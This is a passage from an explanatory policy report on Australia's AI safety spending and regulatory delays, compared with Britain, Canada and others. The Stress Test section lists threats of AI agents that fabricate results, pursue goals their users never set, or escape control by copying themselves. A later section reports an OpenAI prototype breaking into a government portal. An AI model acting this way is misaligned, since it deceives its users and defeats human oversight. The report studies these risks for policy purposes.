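All of this measures activity. It is much harder to show how much safer anyone became, and Beaumont does not try to quantify it. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is probably the best evidence that the government has learnt something it could not have bought elsewhere. It draws on two years of tests, many of them on models that had not yet been released, and finds that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

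The institute also wrote Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models. Governments, companies and academics in many countries use it, along with related tools for testing models' hacking skills and studying how to control them. Australian testers can download the same software for free, so the gap in tools is far smaller than the gap in budgets, but they would still need people who know what to test for.

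British testers often see models before the public does. Chaney points out that they could test Anthropic's Mythos, while Australia had no chance to. Leicht's point that the first organisations to receive the model were all American is compatible with this, because access to test a model is separate from access to use it.

The £66 million leaves out some of the institute's resources. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which other budgets pay for. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had raised £27 million from the institute and its partners by February 2026. If Australia matched the £66 million, adjusted for size, it would still have to provide the computing separately.

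### Computing and research

Capability spending pays for the people, computers and companies that develop or adapt AI. It is usually many times larger than safety spending, and the figures are less reliable because governments combine public money with private promises, and grants with loans and investments that they expect to recover.

The largest figure in the Australian debate comes from Sue Keay, who directs the UNSW AI Institute in Sydney. She told ChannelNews in December 2025 that South Korea was pledging the equivalent of A$112 billion for AI while Australia's new national plan contained "zero new dollars of investment" (ChannelNews' *Is The New National AI Plan Right For Australia?*). She was probably referring to President Lee Jae-myung's pledge of 100 trillion won, which covers several years and includes private as well as public investment. For 2026, the Korean government proposed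 to spend about 10 trillion won on AI, a tenth of the pledge. That is still around A$10 billion in one year, or roughly A$200 per resident. Australia's economy is about the same size, but its budget contains no AI spending close to that amount, so Keay's point still holds.

Britain spends much less than Korea but funds many programmes. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, its largest area of investment, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is nearly £6 a year per resident. The 2025 spending review also promised a twentyfold expansion of public AI computing, up to £500 million for a unit that invests in British AI companies, and up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which Pinsent Masons lists separately. Adding these figures together may count some money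 twice, because the research funder's total includes work it does for DSIT.

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI computing, or nearly C$10 a year per resident. International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026) uses a similar Canadian figure, though it attributes most of its comparison to unnamed experts. Singapore's 2024 budget promised up to S$1 billion over five years for computing, talent and industry, or more than S$30 a year per resident. Both commitments are small compared with Korea's, but each government has a single programme with a stated sum and end date, so critics can later check whether it spent the money.

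Australia's spending is spread across several programs, and much of it has no stated period, so it can't be converted to an annual figure. In its reply to the Senate, the Australian Government listed A$362 million in research grants, A$47 million to train graduates, A$17 million for centres that help small firms adopt AI, and A$5 million for trials in schools. It also listed A$1 billion from the National Reconstruction Fund, but that money is for critical technologies in general, and the fund invests it instead of giving it away. If the A$362 million covered four years, it would come to a little over A$3 a year per resident, roughly a quarter of the British research figure. The government described all of these as existing support, so they should not be counted as new spending.

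The same document mentions US$6.7 billion of investment in Australian data centres in 2024, the second highest in the world. This belongs in a different column because most of it is private money, and Australian researchers can use the computers it buys only by paying the owners. Keay also complained that Australian researchers have fewer specialised AI chips than their colleagues in South Korea, Japan and Singapore, and that the country had not invested in upgrading its supercomputers since 2018. She made the second claim in an interview and gave no figures for it, but the May 2026 budget did not address high-performance computing at all, according to the scorecard in the Australian Academy of Science's *A starting point, not a solution* (2026).

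That budget did include A$1.5 billion for research and science agencies over four years, which the academy says the government funded by cutting other research programmes. The three cuts it itemises total about A$950 million, so on its own figures perhaps a third of the A$1.5 billion could be new to science. Either way, the headline considerably overstates the increase.

The wider figure behind these arguments is research and development (R&D) as a share of GDP, which counts spending by businesses and universities as well as government. As the academy noted in *To make AI work for Australia's interests*, Australia's share has fallen for over a decade and is below the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It was about 1.7% in 2023–24, against an OECD average of about 2.7%. Closing the gap would take about another 1% of GDP, or A$28 billion, every year. The whole A$1.5 billion,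 spread over four years, comes to A$375 million a year, just over 1% of that amount.

This is good evidence that Australia has a weak base for building its own AI, but it is weak evidence about AI safety. Most R&D has nothing to do with AI, and much of the Australian shortfall comes from businesses, which a science budget can influence only indirectly. A good safety institute also costs very little by comparison. Chaney's A$100 million would be less than half of one per cent of the A$28 billion, so a government that underfunds its testers can't plausibly blame a weak research system.

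### The proposed 2.5 per cent levy

Keay worried that foreign companies would build data centres in Australia, pay little tax and take the profits home. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes to address this with a levy of 2.5% on the revenue of AI companies, data centre operators and hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The proceeds would fund public computing, and expertise for government, researchers and businesses. The academy wants this partly because the main programme for national research infrastructure has no certain funding after 2028.

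A levy on revenue is harder to avoid than a tax on profit. A multinational can shift profit abroad by charging its Australian branch for software or branding, but it is harder to hide what Australian customers paid. The yield is also easy to estimate, since each A$1 billion of revenue covered by the levy raises A$25 million. Funding an institute of the size Chaney wants would take A$4 billion of covered revenue, and funding the present one would take about A$300 million.

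The levy's scope is a problem because one sale could be charged several times. Suppose a business pays an AI company A$100, the AI company pays A$40 of that to a cloud provider, and the provider pays A$10 to the owner of a data centre. The levy would apply to all three payments and collect A$3.75. A company that ran the model in its own data centre would pay A$2.50 on the same sale, so the levy would favour the biggest firms unless the law let companies deduct what they pay to others on the list. The academy's outline doesn't settle this, or whether the levy would apply to sales that companies book overseas.

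The levy could also provoke the United States, because most of the companies that would pay it are American. Keay observed that any hint of a digital services tax seems to bring threats of tariffs against Australia. The parliamentary committee on AI recommended only that the government look at ways to share the gains from AI companies and data centres, and consider whether large projects should set aside some computing power for public use. Setting aside computing power would be less provocative than a tax and would help researchers who lack it, but it would not fund salaries.

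### Whether money is the constraint

Chaney argues that Britain gets early access to new models because of its institute's funding. The American case counts against this. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US agency that tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before release. That agency gets about US$10 million a year, according to Mint. Britain's £66 million is about US$89 million, almost nine times as much, at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to US$161 million. Relative to GDP, even Australia spends around eight times more on its institute than the United States does.

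The obvious explanation is jurisdiction. The American government can regulate these companies, buy from them and restrict their exports, so they have strong reasons to cooperate with its testers whatever the agency's budget. Washington can also draw on more than the US$10 million for a test, because the agency works with national laboratories and intelligence agencies that have their own money.

Britain has no jurisdiction over OpenAI or Anthropic, yet both let its institute test their models. The order of events fits Chaney's argument reasonably well. In April 2023 the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute, and in June the prime minister announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give it early or priority access to their models. The taskforce had not yet tested anything, so the companies were not responding to its record. They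 may have been responding to the money, but Britain was also preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety, and the companies had reason to want good relations with the host.

Developers still grant this access voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for access to models among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The US government may also influence access. When Britain's AI minister confirmed in October 2026 that the institute was evaluating the latest models, he said this followed work with the developers and the US government (WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

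So more money would probably help Australia get access, by paying for testers whom developers find useful, but it would not guarantee it. If Parliament passes the planned law and developers have to let outsiders evaluate their models, the limit would be the number of qualified people. Britain spends up to £660,000 per member of technical staff, including grants, policy staff and other costs. At that rate, A$7.45 million would pay for about six technical staff. An institute that spent A$300,000 on each person and nothing on grants or computing could employ about 25. Either team would be testing models from several developers, each of which releases new ones every few months.

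## How long Australia took to answer its AI safety inquiries

Toby Walsh also complained in 2023 that the government had asked the public how to regulate AI and had not replied. Policy lag measures such delays as the number of months between two steps in the policy process, one chosen as the start and the other as the end. Australia's lag depends mostly on which step counts as the start.

The Australian government answered a Senate inquiry on AI on 1 April 2026. The time it took can plausibly be counted from three dates. The first is in 2019, more than six years earlier, when Walsh chaired a report for Australia's learned academies, requested by the chief scientist, that called for more investment in AI and more regulation. The second is 1 June 2023, 34 months before the answer, when the government opened its consultation on "safe and responsible AI". The third is 17 January 2024, 26 and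 a half months before the answer, when the government conceded in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) that the current framework "does not sufficiently address risks presented by AI", including those of frontier models.

It is fairest to measure the response time from when the government conceded there was a problem, because until then it had only asked a question. Measuring from an expert report would make almost any government look slow, since some expert has usually given an early warning.

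| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2023 | The government opens its consultation | |
| 4 August 2023 | The consultation closes | 2 months |
| 17 January 2024 | The government publishes its interim response | 5½ months |
| 5 September 2024 | The government proposes ten mandatory guardrails | 7½ months |
| 4 October 2024 | Consultation on the guardrails closes | 1 month |
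| November 2024 | A Senate committee recommends a dedicated AI law | Under 2 months |
| 12 May 2025 | Ed Husic, the minister who proposed the guardrails, leaves the portfolio | About 6 months |
| 2 December 2025 | The National AI Plan drops the guardrails | Nearly 7 months |
| 1 April 2026 | The government answers the Senate committee | 4 months |

The two consultations were open for 93 of these 1,035 days. For most of the remaining time, the government was responsible for the next step, though a Senate inquiry and an election also took place during the period.

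The end date is also debatable. No binding duty on frontier developers had taken effect by April 2026, so 26 and a half months is only a minimum. But by then the government had decided that it did not need the guardrails, and someone who accepts that decision could end the count on 2 December 2025, after 22 and a half months. Giving both the time to a decision and the time without binding rules is clearer.

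Neither period is long for a law of this kind. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years later. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) pointed to the European example when it argued that complex problems need careful, deliberative reform. This was a reasonable defence of Australia's pace in October 2024, but it became much weaker when the deliberation ended without a law.

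Australia moved faster where a regulator already had the power to act. In January 2024 the government said two online safety standards that would cover illegal material made with AI were still in development. The one that applies to AI services took effect before the end of that year.

### What the government heard in 2023

The consultation drew more than 500 submissions, about a fifth of them from individuals. The Australian Government also counted 345 people at online town halls and over 200 at roundtables. Almost all submitters asked the government to act on the harms of AI. Most agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems that could cause harm, and that low-risk uses, such as sorting parcels, should be left alone.

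Submitters disagreed about what form the rules should take. Industry groups generally wanted the government to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones, perhaps an AI act like those the EU, Canada and South Korea were then pursuing. Submissions named at least ten existing areas of law that might need updating. One open question was whether consumer law on misleading conduct covers a person who makes a deepfake.

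In the most important passage of its interim response, the government accepted that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm before it occurred, and that some harms from AI are irreversible. Both points support ex-ante (preventive) rules, such as a duty to test a system before release.

However, the government was vague about what it would do. It promised in one passage to consider "what" mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another "whether" they were. Readers could reasonably take the response as a commitment or as an open question, and the government later treated it as an open question. It did keep several smaller promises by appointing a temporary expert group, publishing a voluntary safety standard and consulting on mandatory rules.

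### Ten guardrails and three ways to enact them

The mandatory rules appeared in the Australian Government's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*, released on 5 September 2024. Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have had to:

1. set up and publish a process for who is accountable
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and manage the quality of their data
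4. test models, and monitor systems in use
5. keep humans able to intervene
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI
7. let affected people challenge decisions
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. undergo an assessment that certifies compliance

The proposal classed uses of AI as high-risk if they could seriously affect people's rights, health or safety, such as screening job applicants. It also classed highly capable general-purpose models as high-risk, on the reasoning that nobody can foresee all their uses. The guardrails would therefore have applied to frontier developers, at least formally.

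The paper offered three ways to write the guardrails into law. Under Option 1, each regulator would add them to the laws it already enforced. Under Option 2, Parliament would pass a framework law with common definitions and duties, and existing regulators would enforce it in their own fields. Option 3 was a single AI act for the whole economy.

DP-REG (2024), a forum of the competition, communications, online safety and privacy regulators, preferred Option 2 because it wanted regulators to keep control of enforcement in the areas they understood. This makes sense for AI in banking or broadcasting, but Options 1 and 2 are both weak on general-purpose models, because no existing regulator was responsible for the companies that build them.

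Two industry groups, the Australian Information Industry Association and the Tech Council of Australia, welcomed the proposal, according to InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI*. The association's chief executive, Simon Bush, urged the government to hurry, because few sitting days remained before the election due by May 2025. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions on the guardrails by mid-October. The government did not introduce a bill before the election.

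### The Senate inquiry and its deadline

The Senate had set up its own inquiry in March 2024. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Final report* (2024), published that November, made 13 recommendations. The first was to adopt Option 3, a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the whole economy. The committee also wanted the law to explicitly list general-purpose models as high-risk.

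A Senate resolution of 14 March 1973 gives the government three months to answer such a report, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Government responses outstanding to committee reports*. The answer was therefore due in February 2025 but came on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the report and 13 months late.

Governments have rarely taken the deadline seriously. According to the Australian Senate, only one answer complied with the 1973 resolution in its first five years. The government then agreed to answer within six months, but the deadline is now three months again. The main pressure on ministers comes from a list of overdue answers that the Senate's president publishes twice a year. Gill (2023) found that by the end of 2022, answers were overdue for most of the reports tabled that year. One report from 2002 had never received an answer.

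So a late answer is poor evidence that the government neglected AI in particular. More seriously, this answer came four months after ministers had dropped the guardrails, a decision it should have informed, and it mostly restates their plan. The government also grouped the recommendations into seven themes instead of accepting or rejecting each one, which makes it harder to tell what it refused.

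| What the committee recommended | What the government answered |
|---|---|
| A dedicated law for high-risk AI that names general-purpose models (1–3) | Established laws "remain the foundation"; the AI Safety Institute will help ministers and regulators keep them up to date |
| More support for Australian AI capability (4) | Existing grants, and a new funding round for joint projects between businesses and researchers |
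| Protection for workers, including through work safety law (5–7) | A review of work safety laws is considering AI; talks with employers and unions continue |
| Disclosure of, and payment for, copyrighted training data (8–10) | No copyright exemption for text and data mining; consultation on licensing continues |
| A right to ask how an automated decision was made, and a legal framework for such decisions in government (11–12) | The government is considering the right and drafting the framework |
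| A coordinated approach to AI infrastructure (13) | Voluntary principles for data centres, to be developed with the states |

The effect of the delay varied by subject. The committee published an interim report on AI and elections in October 2024, before the federal election of May 2025, but the government didn't answer it until eleven months after the election. This probably did little damage, since the official taskforce on electoral integrity judged that AI had not interfered with running the election. On jobs, the government relied on an official study that expected the most significant effects to be at least a decade away. The study was based on what GPT-4 could do, and OpenAI had released that model in March 2023, so the evidence was three years behind the technology when the government used it.

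Hunter Jay, director of the Sydney AI Safety Space, wrote to the government in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that its answer ignored AI's physical dangers and that the government was moving far too slowly. "Ignored" is too strong, because the government mentioned a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI, and promised that its institute would test frontier models. But it proposed no duty on the companies that build these models, which supports his broader point.

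### The advisory body that never met

In the May 2024 budget, the government announced a permanent AI advisory body to succeed the temporary expert group. By February 2025, the industry department had narrowed 275 applicants to 12, according to Information Age. Husic asked the 12 for their paperwork, and they then heard nothing for six months. In August 2025, under the new minister, Tim Ayres, officials told them the body would not go ahead.

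The department also wanted to tell the unsuccessful applicants, but an adviser in Ayres' office approved telling only the 12. The public found out in December, when the government confirmed the decision in reply to a written question from the opposition (Hawke, 2025, *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI*). A Senate order forced the release of the internal documents in February 2026. Some accounts therefore date the cancellation to December or February, but the August emails came 15 months after the announcement, and the selection took about nine of those months.

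The process cost A$188,337, or about A$15,700 for each nominee, which is trivial in a federal budget. For most of 2025, ministers had no standing body of outside experts to consult while they were deciding whether to keep the guardrails. Critics who lead with the expense miss this more serious problem.

Officials prepared an explanation that cited the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI". A government spokesperson later said that a more dynamic approach, centred on the AI Safety Institute, had replaced the advisory body. But the two bodies would have done different work. The institute tests models and sits inside the industry department, so its staff are unlikely to contradict a minister in public. In February 2026 Walsh, who had served on the temporary group, asked why the government would not want independent advice given "at no cost, and in private", and promised to give his own advice publicly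 from then on.

### The National AI Plan and the case for existing law

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 aimed to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. For safety, it relied on existing law and the new institute. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had earlier called for a pause on the guardrails until officials had checked which risks existing laws already covered. It wanted new AI laws only as a "last resort", and estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade.

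The government gave its fullest defence in its answer to the Senate, where it argued that privacy, consumer, work safety, anti-discrimination and online safety laws already apply to AI, and that ministers can amend them where they fall short. It cited Parliament's August 2024 amendment to the criminal code, which made clear that the offence of sharing sexual images without consent covers images made or altered with AI.

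Several scholars welcomed this approach in the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025). Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, thought that building on existing law would avoid the gaps and overlaps that laws for new technologies often create. Lyria Bennett Moses of UNSW's law faculty liked starting from the values behind discrimination, consumer and privacy law. Emmanuelle Walkowiak, an economist at RMIT University, wanted firms to experiment before the government fixed rules for work that nobody yet understood. Melissa McCradden, an ethicist at the University of Adelaide who declared paid consulting for Google Health, said that strengthening existing systems is often the quickest way to protect people. The online safety standard is evidence for her point about speed.

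Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia made the most practical objection to an AI act, arguing that it is almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also catching ordinary software. This is a good argument against Option 3, which needed a definition of AI for the whole economy. It is much weaker against a law for frontier developers, because that law can rely on a compute threshold.

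Critics of the plan argued that existing laws were written for different problems. In the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025), the AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules. She was referring to AI agents, which can move money or make bookings without checking with the user. Paul Salmon, who studies safety at the University of the Sunshine Coast, said that the existing frameworks and guidelines were not fit for managing AI's risks.

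ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making, counted in a published critique at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory state and federal policies on the use of AI in government alone. It added that the weaknesses its scholars had identified in existing law in 2023 remained largely unaddressed. Bello y Villarino and Fraser took the same view in March 2026, citing the near absence of court cases as evidence.

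Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney agreed with the plan in principle but doubted that ministers would carry it out. He noted that the Treasury had consulted in 2024 on competition rules for digital platforms and had not even published the submissions. If governments seldom amend existing laws, a plan that relies on amending them will do little to protect people, and businesses will still not know which rules to expect.

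### The AI Legislation Stress Test

The Productivity Commission had wanted officials to look for gaps before writing new rules. Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for an Australian AI act, published its own gap analysis, the AI Legislation Stress Test, on 19 August 2025. Greg Sadler was the lead author and Luke Freeman a co-author.

They surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats, using a method adapted from Britain's National Risk Assessment:

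- unreliable agents, which fail at a task and may invent the results
- unauthorised agent actions, in which an agent pursues a goal its user did not set
- misuse of open-weight models, after someone has removed the safeguards
- access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons
- loss of control, in which a system escapes human control, for example by copying itself

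For each threat, the experts judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be. Moderate harm meant at least nine deaths or A$20 million in losses. "Significant" harm started at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and "catastrophic" harm meant more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. The table gives the share of experts who chose each answer. The figures come from Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the government's cyber security review.

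| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate harm or worse is likely (55% chance or more) | Harm would be significant or worse | Harm would be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 78% | 71% | 48% | Not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

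The experts' top priority for policy was access to dangerous capabilities. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) puts its likelihood at 40–50% over five years and the harm, if it happened, at 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion a year. The likelihood is for moderate harm or worse, which a single bad cyberattack could cause, and the experts judged severity separately, so the survey does not support a claim of a 40–50% chance of hundreds of deaths.

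The low threshold also helps explain why 71% thought harm from unreliable agents was likely, because A$20 million is a small amount for a national economy to lose to faulty software in five years.

There are stronger reasons for caution. The organisers wanted an AI act before they ran the survey, and people who agree to assess AI threats probably worry about them more than other experts do. Despite its name, the test measured opinions about government measures and did not apply particular statutes to a set of facts. A lawyer who applied the statutes might find that some existing offence or duty covers more than the experts assumed.

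The report's main finding is more believable because it did not claim that every regulator was failing. Sadler said in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that nobody disputed the medicines regulator's role for AI in medical devices, or the aviation regulator's for AI in aircraft. The problem was that nobody was in charge of general-purpose models. Readers can check this from the regulators' legal responsibilities, without relying on the survey. The report also supported Ayres' approach of using existing regulators for some risks, if he funded it properly. A little over three months later, the government dropped the guardrails and gave its new institute the job of finding gaps.

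### Which criticisms events bore out

The complaint about speed has held up best. When Husic released the interim response in January 2024, he declared that the era of self-regulation was over but would not give a timetable for new rules, according to Brookes in *‘Light on and late’*, on the technology news site InnovationAus. That headline was harsh at the time. The response had come five and a half months after the consultation closed, which is not unusual, and the Australian Academy of Science's *Australian Government’s interim AI response a sensible first step* (2024) welcomed it. Lisa Given of RMIT University also approved of its focus on high-risk uses. The headline looks fairer now, because the government took almost two more years to decide against mandatory rules.

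Nataliya Ilyushina, who had warned in 2023 that too much regulation would hold back small businesses, called the delay "unacceptable" in comments collected by RMIT. She still feared heavy rules would drive companies abroad, but she also thought too little regulation would let cybercrime and other risks stifle growth. Even if the government's delay was partly a concession to business, it also failed people who wanted light rules and wanted to know what they would be.

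By April 2026, ministers had not amended existing law in the areas Nicholls named, as he had predicted. The government had promised a digital duty of care, for example, but Parliament did not pass one until November 2026. It passed eleven months after he wrote, so he was too pessimistic about that law.

Walsh's case is more mixed. UNSW reported that at the National Press Club in Canberra on 25 February 2026, he asked what made Australia so special that it could enjoy the benefits of AI without the new laws that other nations were making. Other nations were making AI laws, but few of those laws bound model developers. According to Information Age, he also told the club that the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice. That is true of the outcome but a little unfair to the process, because the department had developed the ten guardrails with the expert group he sat on and had consulted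 the public on them.

His argument that "fresh harms" need fresh laws rests partly on the offence of sharing deepfake nudes, which the government cites as proof that amending old laws works. Both are right about what happened, which suggests that they disagree less about whether to legislate than about when a law should apply. The amended offence punishes a person who shares an image but does not require the software's maker to prevent the image from being made, and the government itself had found in January 2024 that prevention was missing.

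Events have supported the critics on frontier models. In June 2026 an OpenAI prototype broke into a government portal, much like the unauthorised agent actions in the Stress Test. In November ministers announced a law for frontier developers after all, in effect admitting that existing law was not enough for these companies. The abandoned guardrails might not have been enough either, because they covered AI in high-risk settings in Australia and the prototype was still being trained overseas.

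As in December 2025, the government relies on existing law to regulate AI in hiring, lending and medicine, and its critics say that the law will fail when someone tests it in court.

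## Why governments delay

In January 2024 the Australian government acknowledged that existing law did not do enough about AI, but in December 2025 it decided to rely on existing law anyway. Ministers gave public reasons for the decision, but critics suspected other motives. Ministers' statements make it hard to tell which motive is real, because a minister who fears an American tariff and one who thinks the technology is too new to regulate will both say that the proposals need more work. A better test is to work out what we would expect to see if each explanation were true, and compare that with what other governments did.

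| Possible cause of delay | What one would expect to see if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| The Collingridge dilemma: early rules are guesses and late rules are costly | Ministers cite uncertainty about the harms, then act soon after the harms become plain |
| A policy of trying existing law first | Officials look for gaps in existing law and ministers fill them |
| Turnover and division among ministers | Bills stall at elections and reshuffles, and ministers contradict each other |
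| Fear of losing investment in data centres | Ministers link AI rules to investment, and countries with less at stake move sooner |
| American trade pressure and lobbying | Delays follow threats or complaints, and governments drop the rules that American companies mind most |
| Too few technical staff | Countries with strong testing institutes legislate sooner |
| Belief that a small market can't influence foreign developers | Large markets legislate, while ministers in small ones look for international agreements |

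### The Collingridge dilemma and the Productivity Commission

The British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can cheaply change how it develops but does not know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are plain, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A minimum age for social media, for example, would have been easy to introduce in 2008, when few children had accounts, but nobody had much evidence for one. When Australia's minimum age of 16 took effect in December 2025, companies had to remove a very large number of existing users.

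The dilemma describes drawbacks to both early and late regulation, so it does not favour waiting. A government that took it seriously could just as well pass a short law early and let it expire. The dilemma supports delay only if one also believes that premature rules do more damage than late ones.

The Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) makes that argument for Australia. The Commission wanted officials to start with how people already use AI, or soon will, and ask whether that use is riskier than what it replaces. For example, they should compare a self-driving vehicle with a licensed human driver, not a world without accidents. If the risk is serious, they should check whether existing law deals with it, then whether amending it would, and only then consider a new rule, preferably one that applies to any technology.

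One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that plays inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for longer, a use that worried European lawmakers. Australia already limits driving hours, so exceeding those limits is illegal whatever the cause. The Commission also thought that rules written against imagined harms would be either useless or too broad, and that established companies would learn to exploit them against competitors. It therefore concluded that regulating AI well "requires patience".

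This argument is persuasive about trucks and probably about most uses of AI, but less so about frontier developers, for reasons in the paper itself. A footnote excludes artificial general intelligence because the paper concerns the uptake of existing technology. The Commission also accepts that some harms need rules in advance, such as those from cars, which must meet manufacturing and import standards before anyone drives them. It says that rules should apply to whoever can best control a risk. The developer can best control the risk from a dangerous ability that a model acquires in training.

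If Australia had followed this advice, officials would have looked for gaps in the law early. The Treasury did review consumer law with AI in mind, and the health department reviewed its own legislation. But officials who review one law at a time are unlikely to notice a company that no law covers, and the government gave its safety institute the general job of finding gaps only when it dropped the guardrails.

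### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada was one of the first countries to try to legislate on AI. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law for businesses. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems and to notify the minister if one was likely to cause serious harm. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the government expected to take about two years to write. The government had not consulted the public before introducing AIDA.

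OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and a bill that did not mention general-purpose AI quickly looked dated. In the autumn of 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose systems. Technology companies complained that the bill was vague and out of step with other countries. Many civil-society groups wanted the government to remove AIDA from the bill and start again. The parliamentary committee considered the privacy clauses first and never reached AIDA.

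From September 2024 a dispute over government documents blocked most business in Canada's House of Commons. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended. This killed every unfinished government bill, including C-27, which had been before Parliament for more than 30 months.

AIDA died because of the political calendar, after the government had slowed the bill by joining it to a contested privacy reform. Donald Trump took office two weeks later, so his trade policy did not kill it directly. The new government's choices are better evidence of motive, because it could have brought AIDA back. Mark Carney won the election in April 2025 and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon did not revive AIDA, and within weeks of his appointment he said that Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more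 on the economic benefits of AI.

In June 2026 the Canadian government published an AI strategy with C$2.3 billion of spending. The strategy proposed no new rules for how companies and individuals use AI, according to experts in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens*, but repeated promises of laws on privacy and online safety. The government introduced both bills within days. Bill C-34 would bar children under 16 from social media and require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", for example by having procedures for users who talk about suicide (CityNews' *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill "an important first step" if the government gets the details right (Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step'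 on regulation*).

Bill C-36 is the third attempt to replace a privacy law that Solomon described as older than the iPhone. Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use* reports that the bill would make companies more open about automated decisions but does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". A new regulator could impose fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue. Officials expect the regulator to take 18 months to set up, and CityNews' *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026) reports that its first rules on using personal data to set prices will probably have to wait until then. By that point, Canada would have spent almost six years on AI regulation without imposing a general duty on the companies that build the most capable models.

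Canada's response to American pressure has been mixed. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and Canada abandoned the tax within days. In June 2026 the government moved to block rules that would have made streaming companies, the largest of them American, help pay for Canadian programmes. Yet in the same fortnight it introduced the duty on chatbot companies, which are also mostly American. Australia's Parliament likewise passed its online safety law the day after the American ambassador complained. These few cases suggest that pressure works better against charges on American companies than against rules to protect children, which are popular with voters. They don't show how well it would work against a safety law for frontier developers.

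### The British bill that never appeared

The UK Labour Party's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Weeks later, with the same people in charge, the new government's first King's Speech, which lists planned laws, undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (both quoted in Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

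The planned bill was narrow. It would have legally bound nine companies to their November 2023 agreement to let governments test their frontier models before release, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025). In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. Ministers had expected a draft by the end of 2024, but it did not appear.

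In February 2025 Labour sources said the bill would wait until at least the summer. By then ministers were reluctant to do anything that might discourage investment, particularly from American companies (City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*). Peter Mandelson, the ambassador to Washington, was drafting proposals to make Britain the main hub for American investment in AI. That month, at an AI summit in Paris, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that 66 other countries signed.

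Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked the government whether it had delayed its AI bill because Vice President JD Vance and Elon Musk had criticised European rules. Anonymous Labour sources had already told *The Guardian* that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. The government replied that it was refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment", and promised a consultation. It had still not opened one in spring 2026, according to the Computer Weekly opinion piece *The upcoming King’s Speech*.

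Jackson also mentions a Microsoft report which found that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain over £150 billion. Figures like this are common in lobbying and can mislead. The estimate is for slower adoption across the whole economy, and a duty to submit a few models for testing would not plausibly delay adoption by even one year.

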